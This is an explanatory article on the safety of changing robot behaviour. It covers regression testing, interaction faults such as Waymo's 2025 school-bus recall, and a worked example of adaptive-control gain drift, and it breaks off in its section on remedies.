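# The safety of changing a robot's behaviour: new programs, faulty adaptation and staged trials

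## What it means to change a robot's behaviour

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts through motors. Factory arms, humanoids, driverless cars and automatically controlled aircraft are all robots by this definition. A behaviour change is any alteration that can affect what a robot does, including changes to its software, settings, maps, learned models or the way it adjusts itself while running. Makers and operators change robots to repair faults, add abilities and adapt them to wear and new surroundings. Every change carries the risk that the robot will act differently in a situation it used to handle well, and somebody has to check for this before the robot moves among people.

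### The control loop and where behaviour is stored

Every robot runs a loop. Sensors deliver camera images, distances, joint angles and forces, and software uses them to work out where the robot is and what surrounds it. A policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does, then picks an action. The motors carry it out, which changes the scene and so the next measurement. The loop can be very fast. In Helix 02, the control system of a humanoid made by Figure, one neural network sets whole-body movement targets 200 times a second and another corrects balance and contact forces 1,000 times a second, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. Because each action shapes the next measurement, a small error can grow. If a hand drifts a centimetre, for example, its camera gets a view that the designers did not plan for, and the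 next movement starts from the wrong position.

A robot's behaviour depends on several parts of its system. Code holds the explicit instructions. Settings hold numbers such as a top speed or a gain, which fixes how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Maps hold the robot's assumptions about a place. Network weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what the robot learned from examples, and memory holds stored skills and past experience. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed robot by five parts: policy, perception, memory, workflow (how it breaks a task into steps) and body. The body is included because a technician who replaces a camera or recalibrates a joint changes what the robot does without changing any code.

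Makers are also moving behaviour from code into weights. Figure claims in *Introducing Helix 02* that one network replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reported that the network has 10 million parameters and that Figure had given no error rates or count of attempts. The shift matters to anyone who has to approve a change, because an engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line, whereas two versions of a network may differ in every weight, and no single difference shows in which situations the robot will now behave differently.

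### Four routes of change

| Route | Who makes the change | When | Can anyone inspect it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program | The maker's engineers | At a release | Yes: they can read the code and test it |
| New setting or map | The maker, an installer or the operator | At a release or on site, at any time | Yes, but a readable number does not reveal its effect on motion |
| Retrained model | The maker's training team, often with data from robots in use | At a release, after training | In part: they can test the behaviour but cannot read it off the weights |
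| On-board adaptation | The robot's own adaptation mechanism | During operation | Only the mechanism and its limits, not the values it will arrive at |

A new program or a retrained model arrives as a package, so its maker can test it before releasing it to every robot. The maker can run it on live sensor data without letting it control the robot (shadow mode), or give it to a few robots first (a canary release). Changes to settings are often checked less carefully, although they can matter just as much. If an installer enters too high a weight for the tool on a robot's arm, the controller will push harder than it should, even though the program hasn't changed.

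On-board adaptation is adjustment that happens while the robot operates, without a new release from its maker. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two timescales. In the fast loop, over milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while its stored state stays fixed. In the slow loop, over hours to months, experience produces a candidate for the next version of that state. The slow loop leaves time to check the candidate before the robot uses it. They observe that designers increasingly put such changes into small, removable modules and leave the main weights unchanged. Adaptive control, in which a controller retunes its own parameters from moment to moment, leaves no time for a check before each change takes effect. The University of York's safety guidance *Handling change during operation* tells developers to expect more changes in use that they could not predict during development, including behaviour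 altered by learning.

In practice, one change can combine several routes. A new camera may need a new driver, new calibration values and a retrained model, and different teams may supply these on different dates.

### What a test result covers

Engineers judge a change against a baseline, the last version whose behaviour they tested and accepted. A regression is a situation that the baseline handled correctly and the new version does not. An average success rate can hide regressions. If the baseline succeeds in 88 of 100 trials and the new version in 92, the new version may have succeeded in nine trials that the baseline failed and failed in five that the baseline passed, and those five may be the ones with a person in the room. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots that improve themselves, and recommends running the same set of regression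 tests on every version.

The baseline's own test results are also limited to one configuration (a particular combination of software, settings and hardware) and one operating domain (the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which the robot is approved). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, hold that validation on one gripper, payload, controller or workspace does not support use after any of these has changed. Their list of changes that can void a safety claim includes fine-tuning, firmware updates, sensor recalibration, new tools and new users. After each change, they ask for an analysis of which claims it affects, followed by tests of those claims, rather than a full retest.

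A new gripper shows why. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, took a policy that had learned from about 350 hours of demonstrations, all with the same model of two-fingered gripper. They then fitted the arm with a gripper of another colour, shape and opening width. They also corrected for the geometry, so that the new fingertips would go where the old ones would have gone. Over 48 trials the average progress through the tasks still fell from 89.3% to 69.0%. The loss was uneven: picking and placing barely suffered (100% to 95.8%), while removing an object from a container or surface dropped from 100% to 69.3%. The explanation lay in the wrist camera. The gripper fills a large part of that camera's image, and the policy had grown used to the look of the old one. When the researchers trained a version with the gripper masked out of the picture, it reached 85.1% with the new hardware. So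 the loss is avoidable, at least for simple two-fingered tasks, but only for a team that knows to look for it. (The trials measured progress and not harm, so they show lost competence and leave open how much danger came with it.)

Changing a single dimension of a robot's body can be enough to make a learned model much less accurate. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares two grippers that differ only in how far they open, using models that predict where on an object a grasp is feasible. For grasps that wrap around the object, a model trained on the narrower gripper reached 26.63% overlap with the correct regions for the wider one, compared with 63.26% for a model trained on the wider gripper. Transfer from wide to narrow went much better, so an engineer who tested only that direction would have missed the problem.

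Operating domains also include conditions that nobody wrote down. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) trained a real arm to unplug, clean and reinsert data-centre cables. The policy failed when someone removed a red plastic block from the background, and also when a cable along the arm hung loose instead of being tied. No specification would have listed the block as a condition of safe use. The researchers cropped the camera images to the work area and fitted pulleys that return the cable to the same position. These changes restored reliable behaviour, but they reported that the underlying weakness remained.

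Delay is harder to spot because a slower camera or a busier processor doesn't visibly change the robot's output at any one instant. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, measured the effect of delay in 4,000 simulated episodes with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements). They counted a safety violation whenever the robot pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons of force. With the camera in its training position, a 400-millisecond delay raised the violation rate from 4.5% to 8.0%. Moving the camera 60° around the workspace raised the rate to 21.5% without the delay and 58.5% with it.

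Their measure of the combined effect is a difference of differences. Write R(E, C) for the violation rate with scene change E and computing delay C, where zero means no change. The interaction is then

I = R(E, C) − R(E, 0) − R(0, C) + R(0, 0).

If I is zero, the effects of the two changes add up, and engineers can test them separately. Here, adding the effects would give 25.0%, but the simulated figure was 33.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. Liu and Thapa Magar's explanation is that each change uses up part of a safety margin and harm begins only once the margin is gone, so two changes that are tolerable alone can be dangerous together. This reasoning applies more generally, but the result covers only one policy, one family of table-top tasks and an artificial delay, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere.

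An engineer also cannot assume that a delay that is safe for one robot is safe for another. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real robot moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds for the network's computation. When the researchers raised that computation time to 60 milliseconds, the robot began to jitter and its performance dropped substantially. *VLALagBench* (2026) compares three policies that all succeed about 97% of the time on the standard static tasks. Their performance differs once targets start from other positions or move while the network is still computing, and which policy does best depends on the task and the target's speed.

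The time needed to test every combination of updates from scratch grows quickly. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) gives a small example of a car with two updates available for adaptive cruise control and three for lane keeping, which makes eleven new configurations. The full suite of 224 test cases takes 59 hours of simulation, so running it on all eleven would take about 650 hours, or 27 days. Makers therefore choose which tests to repeat, based on what they think the update could have affected. If they are wrong, they rely on test results that no longer apply and miss a new fault.

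### How a robot differs from a web service

Software companies release new versions of websites many times a day and accept that some will be faulty. This works because they can usually restore the previous version within minutes, and most users lose little. Robot makers have borrowed much of this method, including the rollback, which returns robots to the baseline after a fault. But a rollback restores only software, so it cannot repair a broken object or heal an injured hand. As *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes, it also cannot bring back behaviour that depended on a gripper someone has since replaced.

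Unlike a web server, a robot is also likely to be in motion when its software fails. An arm that loses its controller may be holding a load, and a humanoid may have one foot in the air. Many current policies plan a batch of movements at a time, so the robot can keep carrying out actions chosen before the failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping at once can also be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with a person. Other responses that seem cautious can be dangerous too. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

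People nearby have rarely agreed to take part in a trial, and they cannot tell from the outside which version a machine is running. Robots can also exert large forces. In a lawsuit that Yang, Liu and colleagues also cite, a former safety engineer at Figure alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. This is one party's claim, but even far weaker machines can crush a finger.

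### The case for frequent change

A robot's test results go out of date even if its software never changes. Nguyen and colleagues list four things that keep changing after a robot enters service: the world around it, its own body, the knowledge it draws on and the abilities people expect of it. Joints loosen, sensors drift, and staff rearrange warehouse shelves. A robot with frozen software gradually leaves the configuration and operating domain in which it passed its tests, and no release note records when this happens.

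*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen robot policies, without updating them, on 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. The two episodes in each pair were identical until one thing changed in one of them; for example, the target moved, the camera shifted or an obstacle appeared. Success rates fell by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points, with the largest drops after objects moved or cameras were disturbed. The policy with the highest success rate after the change still failed in 1,336 episodes that it completed when nothing changed, and completed only 264 that it had otherwise failed. The experiment covered sudden changes in simulation, not years of slow drift, and did not test whether updating a policy would restore its performance. The results still undercut the idea that a robot's behaviour stays the same if its software is left alone.

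Once a maker has found a defect in a program, every robot still running that program has the defect, and each day without a repair is a decision to accept the risk. Over-the-air updates, which reach robots by wireless network, can fix some defects quickly, but not all. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) lists motors, gearboxes, brakes, sensors and batteries among the parts that wear or fail in ways software cannot fix. These parts need to be replaced, but replacing one also changes the robot's behaviour, so the old tests need to be reviewed, as with any other behaviour change.

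A fair comparison is therefore between the new version and the baseline as it performs today, on worn hardware and in its present surroundings, rather than as it scored at release. If the baseline has become unsafe and the new version is not ready, the operator can still slow the robot down, keep it out of the places where it now fails, or take it out of service until the tests are done.

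## How a new program alters behaviour that nobody meant to change

A new program can change how a robot's unmodified components behave, because each component uses what the others supply. This can cause an interaction fault, in which every component meets its own specification but the robot as a whole does something that nobody designed. Reviewing the changed code rarely reveals such a fault, since the lines that produce the bad movement may be in old code that the engineers didn't change.

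### How a change travels through the program

A driverless car's software typically works as a chain. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates what each of them will do over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and speed to suit. Suppose the planner has a rule for making room: if the estimated probability that a nearby bus wants to get past exceeds 0.7, drive on. The old predictor seldom gave a waiting bus more than 0.5, so the rule seldom applied. Engineers then train a new predictor, which is more accurate on average but gives some waiting buses 0.8. Its output is still a number between 0 and 1, so the code compiles and the planner passes all its own tests. On the road, the car now drives on in places where it used to wait. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the usual one: the format of a signal stays the same while its typical values move.)

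Before the new predictor was added, the rule in this example was dormant, meaning that the conditions that trigger it hardly ever arose. A fleet can drive millions of miles with a dormant feature in its software and have no trouble from it. Engineers can easily mistake that record for evidence that the feature is safe, even though the record covers only the occasions when the feature acted. Deleting code can also activate a dormant feature. If one rule always slowed the car before a second rule could apply, removing the first lets the second take effect for the first time.

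Components that share a computer can also disturb one another without exchanging data. For example, a speed estimator might read the position of the car ahead every 50 milliseconds and divide the distance moved by the time. If that car is travelling at 10 metres per second, it moves half a metre between readings. Suppose a new version of another component takes up more processor time, and one camera result arrives late. The estimator reads the old position twice and computes a speed of zero. At the next reading, the car appears to have moved a full metre in 50 milliseconds, so the estimator computes 20 metres per second. A planner that relies on these figures may brake hard and then accelerate, although nobody has changed the estimator, the planner or the brakes.

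A new component that keeps more images in memory can also affect other programs, because the operating system may slow down or stop one of them to make room. Which one it stops can differ from run to run. Faults like this are hard to reproduce at an engineer's desk, where fewer programs are running.

An update can also cause faults at start-up, when some components are already running but others have yet to deliver a first measurement. Until a sensor measures a distance, the memory may hold zero or the last value from before the shutdown. If an update makes the camera software start more slowly, a planner that used to get real distances from its first cycle will briefly use this placeholder instead. Engineers who always restart their test robots in the same way will miss this, but some robots in a fleet will wake from sleep or restart halfway through a job. Tesla's 10.3 driver-assistance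 update of 2021, for example, caused false braking in cars that had woken from a low-power state.

### Waymo's release of 20 August 2025

The best-documented interaction fault in a robot fleet involves Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses that had their red lights flashing and their stop arms (hinged stop signs on the side of the bus) extended, and then drove past them. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for such buses, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

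In December Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. A software recall formally declares a defect and its remedy, and nobody has to bring a car in. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had been in the software for some time without producing the dangerous behaviour. The release of 20 August then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

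After that, a car could stop or begin to stop for a school bus, and while it was giving way, the software could conclude from the new predictions that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature would then apply, and the car would drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Each rule makes sense alone, since a car should move if it is blocking a bus but stay stopped while a bus is loading children. The new predictions made both rules apply at once, and the software gave preference to the wrong one. Waymo does not describe in the filing how the prediction method changed or which output led to the decision.

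NHTSA had already opened a federal investigation by then. The opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists media reports as the prompt. The table combines the notice's date with the dates in Waymo's filing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the driverless release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
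| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus has retracted its stop arm |
| 25 September | Earliest of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in the rate of such passes, find the cause and write a repair |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a hotfix, a repair outside the normal release schedule |
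| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 14 November | Latest of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo found the event of 22 September through its own monitoring, but only later recognised it as the first case of this fault. One car passing one bus could have had many causes. The pattern became visible when such events became more frequent, and by then the whole fleet was running the release. Waymo repaired the last car 56 days after the first known event. The recall came more than three weeks after the repair, so it only documented the defect. Waymo reports no collisions from the fault.

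The company also notes that the sensors and the functions for detecting and avoiding people kept working while a car drove past a bus. This lowers the risk of hitting a child. It also means that a monitor checking the sensors for faults would have found none, because the car responded wrongly to correct information.

Waymo says it fixed the problem by changing the software's priorities, so that moving out of the way no longer ranks above staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Nothing in that description suggests that Waymo removed the new prediction method. If the method is still in use, any other feature that depends on predictions still receives the new values, and the repair protects only against the one conflict that engineers had found. The November release also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so a later fall in violations would not show how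 much this repair had contributed.

### Violations after the repair

Most of the public evidence on what happened next comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Elsewhere, a violation may leave no record unless somebody films it. The counts below are therefore minimums, and they are of little use for comparing Austin with other cities.

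On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reporting 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. The district took these five as proof that the updates did not work, but the evidence did not establish that, because 5 November was the first day of a staged installation that ended on the 17th. A car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have been running the old program. To tell whether the remedy failed that day, an investigator needs that car's software version, which NHTSA requested for each incident in its *Information Request ID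 PE25013-1* (2025) to Waymo.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. If the filing is right, every affected car had the remedy by then, so either the repair was incomplete or something else can also make a Waymo car pass a school bus illegally.

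There is good evidence that the release of 20 August was not the only cause. Atlanta's public schools reported six passes between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and an August release cannot explain a pass in May. By 20 November the Austin and Atlanta districts had counted 25 passes between them. Waymo's filing connects 12 citations and the uncited event of 22 September with the defect. Even if all 13 were in those two cities, Waymo has published no cause for the other 12 passes. The defect may also have caused some of these, since the filing counts citations and not every pass leads to one.

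Only a car's internal logs, not video, could show why it passed a school bus. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes a car in Austin on 19 December that slowed without stopping fully while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. That looks different from a car that stops, waits and then sets off, but the first event in Waymo's filing also involved a car that slowed and never quite stopped. The same movement could come from the priority feature, from a failure to recognise the bus's signals or from a prediction that the bus was about to leave. The cause is also uncertain for the Atlanta incident that set off the federal investigation, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled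 After School Bus Passing Problems* dates this incident to 22 September, the same day as the first event in the filing, but neither account identifies them as the same event.

In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the work included collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help a car recognise a bus's signals, but would do little if the car already recognised them and gave priority to another rule. Waymo therefore seems to have been investigating recognition as a separate problem by then, although it has not said so. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed the session.

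The event of 12 January 2026 is the best understood of the later ones, and the account of it does not mention the priority feature. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate, published its preliminary findings in March. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on a four-lane Austin street. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee in Michigan who advises cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a vehicle behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

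Here the car acted correctly until a human assistant's wrong answer changed its behaviour. This is still a failure of interaction, because the planner depended on the assistant's answer much as it depends on the output of the prediction software. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the car needed help, what the assistant could see, or whether the software could reject an answer that conflicted with its camera data. A month before the event, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

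### The dispute over whether the remedy worked

Waymo's position is that the November update achieved a great deal. When it announced the recall, the company said that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers and that it would not suspend service at school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Austin had asked for a halt from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. (Waymo took a more cautious course the following year with errors in freeway construction zones, when it restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, as NHTSA (2026) records.)

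Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about 30 years, disputes the comparison with people. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and puts Waymo's rate of school-bus violations at perhaps ten times that of human drivers, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. The disagreement depends on how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus, a number neither side has published. Austin's police issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses, only 24 of them to Waymo, but human drivers meet far more buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle.

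A program that drives better than the average person can still contain regressions. Waymo's filing shows that, in at least one kind of encounter, the August version drove on where the old one would have waited.

Austin's police also observed that about 98% of drivers who got one citation in the first semester did not get a second. The Texas Tribune reported that Waymo paid each ticket on time but the violations continued, and quoted Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, as saying "The Waymos were not learning". A fine can change how a person drives by the next day, but a fleet's driving doesn't change until the fault is repaired.

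The district's figures support Waymo's claim of improvement. Austin recorded 19 passes in the three months to 20 November and had issued 25 tickets in all by early March, about six more in fifteen weeks. The weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to about 0.4. The size of the improvement is uncertain because those fifteen weeks included the winter holidays and nobody has published how many Waymo cars were on Austin's roads in each period.

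On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy works. In its summary, NHTSA writes that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had finished installing the repair. The query is also meant to find the causes of these later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and includes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" and has had no citations since March 2026.

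A majority of incidents after the repair could still reflect a lower weekly rate, because the faulty program was in broad use for about nine weeks, whereas almost a year had passed since the repair when NHTSA opened the query. NHTSA's definition of an incident is also wider than the defect in the recall, since it includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load, whether or not the car slowed first. NHTSA has given no count and no breakdown by cause. Waymo's reply is incomplete too, since the months without citations include the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The query does establish that removing the one known interaction did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

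### Which tests could have exposed the interaction

Waymo's filing doesn't list the tests that the August release passed, and NHTSA has asked for all of them. But the description of the fault is precise enough to show which kinds of test could have found it.

Testing the components one at a time had almost no chance of revealing the change in behaviour. A test of the new predictor compares its forecasts with what road users went on to do, and the new predictor may well have scored better than the old one. Engineers often test a planning feature with recorded or made-up predictions to keep the test repeatable. If the recordings came from the old predictor, the feature for priority vehicles would have activated no more often than before.

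A simulation of the whole program could have exposed the fault if it had included a school bus with its signals on and a car placed where it might seem to be in the way, perhaps with another priority vehicle nearby. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault, because the affected cars did stop or slow down and failed some seconds later. To pass, the car would have had to stay where it was until the bus's lights were off and its arm was back. Engineers can apply such a condition to every simulated scene that contains a school bus, whatever the scene was meant to test, and so may catch interactions that nobody thought to script.

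Engineers can also compare versions by feeding recorded drives to the old and new programs and looking for moments when their decisions differ. A recording of a car waiting behind a stop arm would have shown the old program holding still and the new one setting off. The recording is of no use beyond that point, since the other road users in it react to a car that stayed put, but the first difference is enough to start an inquiry. A new prediction method changes thousands of small decisions, most of them harmless, which makes the few that matter hard to notice. Counting how often each feature takes effect under each version helps. If the feature for priority vehicles had suddenly begun acting many times more often, engineers would have had a reason to look at it even though nobody had edited it.

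A rough calculation suggests that ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, according to an NHTSA figure reported in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Over the nine weeks of broad use, that makes about 18 million miles, or one linked citation for every 1.5 million. At that rate, a road trial of 100,000 miles would have a 94% chance of producing no citation. Citations miss many events, but even if the fault were ten times as common, there would be about an even chance that it never occurred during the trial. Most American schools are also closed from June until sometime in August, so road tests in the weeks before 20 August would have involved few encounters with school buses in service.

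Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new that autumn, the miles behind Waymo's safety record were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would act around school buses. The filing confirms that at least this fault was new. A long record still has some value because much of the program carries over from one release to the next, but the carried-over code can include a dormant feature.

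Testing the driving software alone would not have caught the remote assistant's wrong answer on 12 January. To catch such errors, engineers have to test the software and the remote staff together. For instance, they can send assistants recorded scenes with known answers and measure how often the assistants are wrong, how long they take and how much they can see through the camera. Engineers also have to decide what the car should do when an assistant's answer conflicts with its sensors. If a repair to the driving software makes cars wait longer at school buses, the cars may send more questions to the same number of assistants, and the error rate measured under the old load may no longer apply.

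## How a robot adapts while it runs, and how a fault in that process grows

The fault in Waymo's cars was introduced by a software release on a known date, so engineers could compare the program before and after it. When a robot adapts while it runs, engineers have no such date. The program stays the same, but the controller keeps adjusting its own parameters, so a robot that passed its tests on Monday may behave differently by the time it causes an accident on Friday.

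Adaptive control is the best-understood form of on-board adaptation. The controller adjusts a few gains based on what it measures, whereas a learned policy may have millions of weights. Engineers use adaptive control when a machine's response varies too much for one fixed setting, such as when an aircraft flies in both thick and thin air or an arm lifts a load of unknown weight.

### A reference model, an error and an update law

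Take a machine with one measured quantity x, such as the speed of a joint, and a motor command u:

dx/dt = ax + u.

The designer does not know the number a. If it is positive, any deviation grows by itself, as when a pole balanced on end starts to tip. The designer does know how the machine should respond to a command r, and writes this down as a reference model, a small simulation that runs alongside the machine:

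dx_m/dt = −λx_m + λr.

Here λ sets the speed of the response. With λ = 2, the model closes about 63% of the gap to a new command in half a second. The controller applies u = −kx + λr. If its gain k equalled k* = a + λ, the machine would follow the same equation as the model. Since nobody knows a, the controller has to find a suitable k during operation. It computes the tracking error e = x − x_m and changes k by an update law:

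dk/dt = γxe.

The constant γ is the adaptation rate. If x is positive and larger than the model's value, the feedback is too weak and k rises. If x is positive but smaller than the model's value, k falls.

This particular law makes a stability proof possible. Subtracting the two equations of motion gives de/dt = −λe − (k − k*)x. The proof then uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that acts like stored energy:

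V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Differentiating V and substituting the update law cancels the terms containing the unknown k*, leaving dV/dt = −λe². V therefore never increases, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit, and for any bounded command the error shrinks to zero. Burken, Nguyen and Griffin's *Adaptive Flight Control Design with Optimal Control Modification* uses the same construction with matrices for a simulated F-18 fighter.

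V stops falling as soon as the error is zero, whatever the gain is at that moment. A machine can thus track its model perfectly with a k far from k*. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The machine has the form that the designer wrote down, with no extra lag, flexing or delay between command and motion.
- The unknown number is constant, or changes slowly compared with the motion.
- A change in the command can cancel the effect of the unknown number, and the designer knows in which direction the command pushes.
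- The sensor measures x exactly, and no outside force acts on the machine.
- The actuator can deliver any command that the controller sends.

Every real machine violates some of these assumptions. Motors and hydraulic cylinders, for example, have a top speed. Limits on speed and acceleration can make a control loop unstable, and their combined effects remain largely unexplored (Marino and Sodja, 2026, *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*). Researchers can extend the proof to cover some violations. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presents an adaptive controller whose stability guarantee allows for hard limits on the size and speed of the actuator's movement. According to the paper, a common method for coping with saturated actuators can destabilise certain adaptive systems, so engineers cannot assume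 that a fix for ordinary controllers will work on adaptive ones.

### A sensor offset that takes 40 hours to cause a failure

A small constant error in a sensor is enough to defeat the basic law. Suppose the machine should hold still, so that r and x_m are both zero. The error is then x itself, and the update law becomes dk/dt = γx². Now let the sensor read y = x + b, where b is a fixed offset. The controller has only y to work with:

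u = −ky, dk/dt = γy².

To keep the reading at exactly zero, the controller would have to hold the machine at x = −b. But the machine tends to move away from there, so holding it takes a steady push, and the controller pushes only when y differs from zero. Once k is larger than a, the machine settles where the two effects balance, at

y = ab/(a − k).

This reading is small but never zero, and its square is always positive, so k never stops rising. Each increase makes the reading smaller and the next increase slower. If k starts near a, it follows approximately

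(k − a)³ = 3γa²b²t.

With a perfect actuator, this would do no harm. Suppose instead that the actuator responds through two successive lags of 0.05 seconds each, which the designer left out of the model. With a = 1, the loop's behaviour at a given gain depends on the roots of

(s − 1)(0.05s + 1)² + k = 0,

and the standard test for such equations, Routh's criterion, shows that the loop is stable only for k between 1 and about 36. Above that, the machine swings back and forth about three times a second, and the swings grow.

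The table shows the drift for b = 0.1 and γ = 10. The last column gives the gain margin, the factor by which the gain could be multiplied before the loop became unstable.

| Time since start | Gain k | Size of the reading y | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 | 0.038 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 11.3 | 0.010 | 3.2 |
| 8 hours | 21.5 | 0.005 | 1.7 |
| 24 hours | 30.6 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| 40 hours | 36.1 | 0.003 | 1.0 |

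A one-hour trial would miss this fault and make the controller look good. The error reading falls by almost three quarters between the first minute and the end of the hour, so an engineer who plots it would think the machine is improving. The gain k grows without limit, as the cube root of time, but a plot of it can appear to level off because k rises by about 10 in the first hour and by less than 1 in the eighth.

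The failure is abrupt. Just before the limit, k rises by less than 0.0001 per second. If the swings reach a size of 1, the average of y² is 0.5 and k rises by 5 per second, about 60,000 times faster. This makes the swings grow even faster.

Running the trial for longer helps only if the conditions match those in use. The time to failure varies with the inverse square of the offset, so a robot with an offset of 0.2 would fail after 10 hours and one with an offset of 0.05 after 160. Within a fleet, the failures would look like unrelated breakdowns. A robot that works eight-hour shifts never gets near the limit if switching it off resets k, but it fails at the end of its fifth shift if it saves k overnight. Random sensor noise has the same effect as an offset, because the law squares it, so positive and negative errors both raise k. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no offset would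 raise k to the limit in about ten hours.

A better short test is to knock the machine and time how long it shakes. After one hour of drift, the shaking dies down to about a third of its initial size in 0.3 seconds; after 24 hours, this takes 1.6 seconds. Testers would need to repeat the knock at intervals and compare the results, since a single measurement reflects only the gain at that moment. Dydek (2007) describes a related problem with certification in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*. The usual methods of calculating margins assume fixed gains, so they apply to an adaptive controller only once its parameters have settled. The drift in this example is slow enough for the margin at a given moment to be meaningful, but this is not true of a controller that changes its gains within a second or two. Dydek's thesis uses numerical simulation to work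 out margins during that phase.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a dead zone, a rule that stops the update whenever the reading is smaller than some threshold d. With d = 0.05, k stops at 3, far below the limit, but the machine is less accurate. It rests 0.15 from its true target, whereas the drifting controller would have brought it to nearly 0.10 before failing. The designer also has to know roughly how large the offset can be, because k stops at a(1 + b/d). A badly damaged sensor with an offset of 2 would raise k to 41, past the limit. A wider dead zone keeps k below the limit for larger offsets but also ignores more real errors.

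Leakage is a term that constantly pulls the gain back towards zero:

dk/dt = γy² − σk.

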